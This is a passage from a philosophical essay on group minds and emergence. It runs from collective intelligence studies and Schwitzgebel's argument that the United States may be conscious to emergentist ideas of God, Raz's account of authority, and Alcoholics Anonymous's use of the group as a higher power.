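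Researchers also disagree about what the factor measures. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups in their studies. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor. Woolley and two co-authors defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

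*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis, covering 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill. This is more believable than a picture in which individual ability hardly matters. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team, and that the analysis left out published studies that used other tests.

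Rowe and colleagues ran their own experiment with 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. The sample was small, but the original team has also moved towards a more complicated account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the data from 1,356 groups and found a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

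Even if the factor *c* were well replicated, it would be a summary of how groups perform, not a separate mind. If groups do better when their members take turns speaking, that is because of how those members interact. A manager could still use *c* to choose between teams, provided it predicts their later work better than individual tests do.

### Buildings, documents and laws

In *The Ant Trap* (2015), the philosopher Brian Epstein rejects a view that individualists and their critics usually share, that a society consists of people. He thinks this view leads us to treat a society like an ant colony and assume that facts about its members and their relations must settle everything about it.

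One of Epstein's examples is Starbucks. Suppose a power failure ruins so much of the company's stock overnight that it owes more than it owns. It becomes insolvent while its staff and owners are asleep, without any change in anyone's beliefs or actions. So facts about people don't determine all the facts about the company, which also depend on its buildings, machines and stock.

Laws and documents can matter in the same way. The powers of the United States Supreme Court depend on the Constitution and earlier legislation, as well as on what the nine justices think or do. Epstein also separates the question of what makes a particular piece of paper a dollar bill from the question of what put the rule for dollar bills in place. The paper is a dollar bill because an authorised office printed it. Laws, officials and the habits of people who use money help explain why that rule exists.

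An individualist can reply that explanations like Watkins's always included people's resources and physical surroundings. This reply defends explaining events through individuals, since shareholders respond to the insolvency only after they learn of it. But it doesn't save the claim that social facts supervene on facts about people alone. It also doesn't support the view that societies form a neat level above people, because warehouses and documents aren't people, just as blood plasma isn't made of cells.

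Epstein's examples don't support strong emergence either. Ruined coffee is as physical as a person, so a company could depend on more than people and still depend entirely on physical things.

### Is the United States conscious?

An agent in List's sense might have goals without feeling anything. Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that some groups probably do have feelings if materialism is true. Materialism here is the view that we are conscious because the matter in us has the right organisation.

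Schwitzgebel starts with rabbits, which most materialists think are conscious. He imagines two intelligent species on other planets. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while still exchanging signals by light. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of nerve cells. Antheads enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect understands it.

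Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that such creatures were conscious if they talked and behaved much as we do. A conscious being can then have parts that are far apart, and those parts can be animals. The United States has people as parts, and it does many of the things that materialists usually associate with consciousness, such as pursuing goals, responding to attacks, counting its own population and negotiating with other countries. Schwitzgebel thinks it does these things at least as intelligently as a rabbit would.

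Schwitzgebel also roughly compares the number of connections in a brain and in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one in 300 of those cells is responding to something that other people have made or done, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections. This is weak evidence that the country is conscious, since a huge computer download isn't conscious, and Schwitzgebel puts more weight on how the country uses its information.

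One could resist the argument by saying that a conscious thing can't have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam assumed this in the 1960s, partly to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain. Ned Block imagined tiny conscious creatures taking over the work of someone's nerve cells. The person would act and talk exactly as before, but under Putnam's rule would no longer feel anything.

François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group isn't conscious if it seems conscious only because its members have conscious thoughts about the group. Under this rule, antheads could be conscious because their insects don't think about the whole animal, but the United States would not be, since diplomats and soldiers have to think about the country to do their jobs.

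Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* with a story about Leo, who handles underwater video for a conscious group. One day Leo feels depressed and keeps working only out of duty to the group. His thoughts about the group are now necessary for his work, so on one reading of Kammerer's rule the group stops seeing that part of the sea. When Leo cheers up, the group sees it again, although the group's information and behaviour never changed. Kammerer could avoid this by defining "necessary" more strictly, but Schwitzgebel thinks a strict enough definition might never apply to anything.

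David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, another objection: the United States' abilities may come mostly from those of its people and only slightly from how they interact. Two people talking inside a mammoth's hump could make it act intelligently, but we wouldn't think the mammoth itself had a mind. Schwitzgebel answers that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain also do much of their work before sharing the results, and that the United States has hundreds of millions of parts instead of two. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because one diplomat can understand a whole treaty, while no part of a rabbit's brain can run the rabbit's life.

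List makes the objection more precise with integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's disputed theory that a system is more conscious the higher it scores on a measure called Φ. In a simple version, we divide the system into two parts, set one part at random and measure how uncertain this makes the next state of the other. We then do the same in the other direction and add the results. Φ is this total for the division where it is lowest relative to the number of components in the smaller part.

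If two switches each copy the other's last position, setting either one at random makes the other's next position completely uncertain, which counts as 1 bit. The two directions add up to 2 bits, and there is only one way to divide the pair, so Φ is 2. If each switch ignores the other and reverses its own position, Φ is 0.

Φ is therefore low whenever two large halves of a system are only weakly connected. List expects companies and countries to have low Φ because their departments work fairly independently and individuals do most of the thinking. He concludes that groups have little or no consciousness, probably less than a mouse. Tononi's theory also says that when one system is part of another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious, so if people have higher Φ than their country, the country is not conscious.

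Nobody has calculated Φ for a country, and a high Φ may not be enough for consciousness. Aaronson has described a system that only does mechanical arithmetic but would score very high. List can accept this, because his argument assumes only that consciousness requires a high Φ, not that a high Φ guarantees it. But *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle integrate enough information, and List agrees that a group in science fiction might.

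Schwitzgebel isn't sure what to conclude from the argument. It may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to find a theory that excludes it, or a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness. He also distinguishes being conscious from having irreducible powers. Someone can believe that a person is really in pain and that the pain is nothing more than activity in the brain. Similarly, the United States could be conscious even if the combined actions of its people explained everything it did.

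## From larger wholes to higher powers

If the United States were conscious, it would have a mind and be larger than any of its citizens, but it wouldn't follow that anyone should worship it. Over the last century or so, various philosophers, sociologists and theologians have nevertheless looked to larger wholes for something like a god. Some found it in society, some in the universe, and some in a future stage of evolution.

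Their arguments, taken together, suggest an inference with five steps:

1. Something is larger than a person.
2. It has properties of its own.
3. It influences the people who belong to it.
4. It has a mind, or at least aims.
5. Those people should defer to it or worship it.

Few of these writers rely on all five steps. Some of the best objections come from people who believe in a higher power themselves.

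### A god that has not emerged yet

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander*, Alexander's book *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920) describes the world as a hierarchy with space and time at the bottom and matter, life and mind emerging in turn. In the chapter *Deity and God*, from the Gifford Archives, he argues that we have no reason to think mind is the last in the series. He calls the next quality deity.

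Alexander uses "deity" as a relative name for the next higher quality, so for living things without minds, deity was mind. We can't know what deity will be like for us. Alexander warns against assuming that it will grow out of human minds, which would be like seaweeds assuming that minds must grow out of seaweed.

Alexander's God is the whole universe as it strains towards deity, a quality it doesn't yet have. Alexander thought that if deity did appear, it would belong to many limited beings, as mind does now, and that these gods would have a still higher quality ahead of them. So in his view, a God who is both infinite and fully divine never actually exists.

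Alexander was extrapolating from a short series. He expected it to continue because time is endless and, in his system, drives the growth of new qualities. But time isn't enough on its own. The Moon is about as old as the Earth and, as far as anyone knows, has never produced life.

Lloyd Morgan, whose lecture *Emergence* discusses Alexander at length, asked, "Higher in what sense?" He answered that one kind of event is higher than another if it can't occur without the other, but the other can occur without it. There is no mind without life, and no life without chemistry. This ranks things clearly, but not by worth. Toothache can't occur without teeth, while teeth can exist without toothache, so toothache is higher than teeth in this sense without being better.

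Morgan insisted that scientists can describe each new level without appealing to an outside power. He believed in God "under acknowledgment", meaning that the belief went beyond the evidence without contradicting it. His God directs all of evolution and is active in everything, in a quartz crystal as well as in a human being. He thought that some people also reach a quality of deity, and he allowed that one unique person, presumably Christ, might have reached the top.

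The writer Brendan Graham Dempsey has recently proposed a religion, Emergentism, with a similar series. *Designing Meaning 3.0* describes matter, life, mind and culture as stages by which the universe comes to know itself. In his account, the universe gets ever closer to "God consciousness", in which the difference between the knower and the known disappears, but never fully reaches it. Dempsey writes, "For God to emerge, we must play our part," and suggests designing new religious symbols as one way to do so.

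In *Brendan Graham Dempsey's Emergentism*, an essay co-written with ChatGPT, Visser objects that a sequence of events isn't the same as a direction. Parasites, for example, often lose structures their ancestors had. A universe that contains learners need not itself learn, just as a library full of readers doesn't read. In *The Return of Teleology*, Visser asks why anyone should call increasing complexity "God".

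Dempsey does offer a rough measure of complexity, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass. The Sun releases about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting person uses about 1. The measure therefore ranks people above the Sun, as Dempsey would want, but it also ranks mice above people, since a resting mouse uses about 9 watts per kilogram.

### Powers that people create together

Durkheim thought the higher power already existed. In *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912), he argued that religious forces are "only transfigured collective forces". His main evidence came from reports about Aboriginal Australian clans, each of which had a totem, usually an animal or a plant. People spent much of the year in small, scattered groups. When they gathered for ceremonies, the excitement made them feel that an outside force had taken hold of them. Durkheim argued that this force was real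 and came from the gathering itself, but that people attributed it to the totem, whose image surrounded them.

Durkheim thought something milder happens every day. In a passage that Birindelli (2014) quotes, he says that people who do their duty feel lifted by their neighbours' respect, and he compares them to a believer who feels the kindly gaze of a god.

Durkheim never visited Australia, and the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard later objected that the clans were widely dispersed. The groups that lived and acted together were bands and tribes. This weakens Durkheim's account of totems more than his general idea, since any crowd can excite the people in it.

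Nancy Ellen Abrams, a lawyer who writes about science, proposed a more hopeful version in *A God That Could Be Real* (2015). An economy emerges from countless trades without anyone designing it, and Abrams thinks God emerges in a similar way from everything people aspire to. This God didn't create the universe and couldn't have existed before there were people.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman instead uses the word "God" for the natural creativity of the universe, which keeps producing organisms and ways of life that nobody could have listed in advance. But he also regards God as a human invention. Shani (2014), in *Naturalized Sacredness*, quotes his remark that "it has always been us, down the millennia, talking to ourselves". Shani objects that people who have religious experiences feel they are meeting something far beyond human limits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans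 invented it.

Durkheim, Alexander and Shani all start from much the same feeling, that something greater than oneself is present. Durkheim traces it to society, Alexander to the universe, and Shani to a reality that surpasses anything human. All three explanations predict the feeling, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right. Durkheim's has the advantage that we can look for the cause, for example by checking whether the feeling is stronger in a crowd. Hermits who have the feeling are a problem for his explanation, although he could reply that a hermit still thinks in terms learned from other people.

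The psychologist Richard Beck applies emergence to evil. In Experimental Theology's *Enchantment, Emergence, and Egregores*, he describes egregores, spirits that a group creates and that then control the group. He takes the term from the Christian occult writer Valentin Tomberg. Beck wanted to help Christians who doubt that demons exist make sense of dark forces in society. He compares these forces to the organisation of an ant colony, which outlives every ant, and to a storm cloud, which moves the water it is made of.

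Biologists and meteorologists can explain both examples without a spirit. In many species, ants follow scent trails that earlier ants laid and add more scent as they go, so a trail can outlast the ants that started it. Moving air carries a cloud's droplets. Beck accepts that the forces he describes are impersonal and that an egregore can't do anything its group can't. He also thinks people should fight egregores, so at least some of his higher powers deserve no deference.

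### God as a whole acting on its parts

Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest, and the theologian Philip Clayton wanted to explain how God could act in the world without breaking the laws of nature. Both are panentheists, who believe that the world is in God but that God is more than the world. Leidenhag (2013) explains in *The Relevance of Emergence Theory in the Science–Religion Dialogue* that they model God's action on the influence of a whole on its parts, or of a mind on its body. God would influence the world as a whole, and particular events would then follow without breaking the chain of natural causes.

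One of Peacocke's examples is a layer of liquid heated from below. If the bottom is hot enough compared with the top, the liquid starts to circulate in a regular pattern of six-sided cells. Peacocke took this as a case of the whole influencing its molecules. Sharpe and Walgate (2003), in *The Emergent Order*, reply that we don't say the solar system arranges its planets in orbits, because gravity explains the orbits better. Similarly, the cells can be explained by warm liquid rising, cooling and sinking, with each bit of liquid pulling on its neighbours.

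The example creates a problem for Peacocke's theology. The pattern depends on how the molecules affect each other and on the heat from below. If God's influence is like the molecules' effects on each other, it consists of things in the world affecting each other, and God adds nothing to it. If it is like the heat, God acts on the world from outside, which is what Peacocke and Clayton were trying to avoid.

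Leidenhag finds a similar dilemma in their claim that everything in the world ultimately consists of matter and energy. If nothing else exists, God can't be more than the world. If God is more, there are at least two basic kinds of thing, and their view is much closer to traditional belief than they suggest. A believer may accept two kinds of thing, but then the theory of emergence hasn't solved the problem of how one acts on the other.

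Clayton also argues that, in the series of levels, it would be "arbitrary to stop the progression with mental predicates" (quoted in Simpson 2013, *Emergence and Non-Personal Theology*). He adds that God must be at least personal, because persons are the most complex things to have emerged so far.

Simpson replies that emergence doesn't favour any level. In Terrence Deacon's theory, which Clayton admires, bodies, brains and ecosystems all keep themselves going by limiting what their parts do. The theory doesn't single out persons as a model for God. Simpson thinks the theory fits better with religious ideas about balance, such as the Navajo idea of harmony, than with a God who has intentions.

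A traditional God also doesn't fit the order in which emergence happens. An emergent whole depends on its parts and can't exist before they do, whereas a creator exists before the world and doesn't need it. Alexander accepted that deity would be a product of the universe. Clayton wants a God who also transcends the universe, and admits that emergence is "not in the end adequate" to explain divinity without further metaphysics. Peacocke was cautious too. As Sharpe and Walgate point out, he said that biologists call some levels higher "for convenience only".

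### From size to aims

Whether larger wholes have new properties is easier to test with ordinary objects than with gods. A tumour one centimetre across can contain hundreds of millions of cells, and it can have its own blood supply, which no single cell has, because its cells release signals that make nearby blood vessels grow into it. A heap of gravel can be larger than the tumour, but its mass is the sum of the masses of its stones. So inferring new properties from size requires an extra premise, that the parts are organised or affect each other in the right way.

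A whole's new properties must also affect its members, as prices often do. Suppose five people each want a sack of rice and would pay at most £10, £8, £6, £4 and £2. Five farmers have one sack each and would accept no less than £1, £3, £5, £7 and £9. At any price between £5 and £6, three people want to buy and three farmers want to sell.

Then the farmer who would have accepted £1 loses their crop. At £5.50, three people now want the two sacks for sale, so the price rises to between £6 and £7, and the person who would pay only £6 goes without rice. The market has influenced this person without having any aims. Nobody decided this, and the other buyers may not know that the person exists.

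To tell whether a whole that has influence also has aims, we need to know how it works inside. A company can have aims in List's sense because its meetings and managers turn many people's opinions into goals that the company acts on, whereas the rice market has no comparable process.

Mobs can look purposeful. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two others takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

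A news report might describe the first crowd as a violent mob and the second as peaceful people with one troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Beck is therefore right that a group can behave in ways we wouldn't expect from its members' characters. But anyone who knew how many others each person needed to see taking part before joining in could predict both outcomes, without supposing that either crowd has a spirit or a mind.

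Alexander reached a similar conclusion in *Deity and God*. He noted that an inflammatory speech might not move someone listening alone but could start a riot at a meeting, where people catch the excitement from each other. But he denied that crowds, families or states have minds of their own. So although he expected something higher than mind to emerge, he didn't think societies were already an example of it.

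### Worth and authority

Even if a whole has aims, they may be bad. A criminal gang can plan, give orders and punish members who disobey, and it can be much larger than any of its victims. The last step therefore needs a premise about value. People who call something "higher" may mean that it is better than other things or that it has a right to direct them, and these claims need different arguments.

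| Whole | One of its members | What the whole has that the member lacks | Does the whole have aims of its own? | Should the member defer to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour | A cancer cell | Its own blood supply | No | No, a cell can't owe anything |
| Rice market | A buyer | A market price | No | No |
| Granovetter's mob | A rioter | The strength of 100 people | No | No, it is worse than most of its members would be alone |
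| Criminal gang | A new recruit | A division of labour | Yes | No |
| Court | A judge whom the others outvote | The power to give a binding verdict | Yes | Usually, on legal questions |

Franklin (2020), in *Emergentism as an Option in the Philosophy of Religion*, gives a reason to separate worth from size. He says a person's death is a tragedy, but the explosion of a lifeless galaxy is "merely a firework". The remark supports a worldview that he wants philosophers to take seriously, though he doesn't argue that it is true. On this view, there are no gods, and nothing had moral worth until matter happened to produce beings who were conscious and could reason. Someone might reject this history and still agree about the galaxy, in which case what a thing is like matters more than how large it is.

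In *Deity and Value*, also from the Gifford Archives, Alexander tried to link the next level to goodness. He thought God, as the whole world, is neither good nor evil, because the world contains both. But he held deity is on the side of goodness, since good things tend to survive and make the next level possible. This argument is weak because he counted whatever survives in the long run as good. Surviving doesn't make something good in the ordinary sense, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

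He also accepted that beings with deity could behave badly. He thought the difference between good and bad appears among limited beings at every level, so there could be bad angels just as there are bad people. If we met a being from the next level, we would therefore still have to find out whether we could trust it.

Graves (2009), in *The Emergence of Transcendental Norms in Human Systems*, puts values at the top. He argues that standards of goodness, beauty and truth emerge when cultures interact, and that people can use them to judge any particular culture. This would help to explain why we shouldn't simply defer to our own society. But Graves also points out that war is an emergent property that requires at least two societies. If war and shared standards both emerge from contact between societies, that origin can't be what makes the standards worth following.

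In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better, by the standards that already apply to you, by following their directions than by relying on your own judgement. An air traffic controller has this kind of authority over pilots because the controller can see where all the planes are. This authority doesn't depend on size, since one controller may direct planes that carry thousands of people. It is also limited to matters the controller is better placed to judge, such as the altitude at which each plane should fly.

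Worship requires more than this. In *Deity and the Religious Sentiment*, another chapter from the Gifford Archives, Alexander says that religious feeling requires a God who is greater than people, extends over everything, differs from people in kind, and responds to them. He thought that reasoning alone could lead us to a universe that tends towards deity, "though we could not discover it to be worshipful". He relied on religious emotion to find it worshipful.

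In his modest account of God's response, people who pray gain strength from the universe's tendency towards deity, but the universe doesn't answer their prayers with outward actions, as a friend might answer a request. The strength is real if they feel it, but it could also come from the act of praying or from the other people in the room.

### A group as a higher power

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) began in the United States in 1935. The second of the twelve steps its members follow is to believe that a power greater than themselves can help them, and the third refers to God "as we understood Him". In *Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions* (1953), AA tells newcomers who don't believe in God that they can make AA itself their higher power. It reasons that the group contains many people who have solved a problem the newcomer has not.

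This avoids most of the difficulties with the five-step inference. The group only has to be better than the newcomer at staying sober. It doesn't need a mind or any property that can't be explained in terms of its members. Raz's test for authority fits this case well, because someone who has repeatedly failed to quit drinking without help has a good reason to follow the advice of people who have succeeded. Shani's objection to Kauffman doesn't apply either, since the newcomer didn't invent the group.

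Leidenhag suggests a similar way to read people who call nature sacred without believing in the supernatural, which is to treat their statements as encouraging a useful attitude. For example, calling nature sacred may lead people to take better care of it. Whether it does depends on how people respond, not on whether the universe has a purpose.

Researchers can test practical claims like these. In a 2020 Cochrane review, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri compared treatments that encourage AA attendance with alternatives such as cognitive behavioural therapy. After a year, about 42% of people in the AA-based treatments were completely abstinent, compared with 35% in the others. This is good evidence that the programme helps some people, though most people in both groups had drunk again within the year.

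The review doesn't show that belief in a higher power was the reason. In 2012 Kelly and colleagues analysed data from an earlier large trial and found that AA helped mainly by changing who people spent time with and making them more confident that they could stay sober in social situations. Increased spirituality also seemed to help people with more severe problems. The results fit the idea of the group as a higher power fairly well, since much of the benefit came from other people.

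However, the group can't easily replace God throughout the programme. The seventh step is to ask God to remove one's shortcomings, and the eleventh involves prayer. Several American federal appeals courts have ruled that officials can't force prisoners or people on probation to attend such programmes, because their content is religious. A member can pray for the effects of praying without believing anyone is listening, but some people find this dishonest or can't do it.

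Whether someone can rely on a group also depends on the group. A cult may be larger than a new member and offer real comfort and help with a drinking problem, while also taking the member's savings and cutting off contact with family. Its success with drinking is a reason to follow its advice about drinking, but not to give it money.
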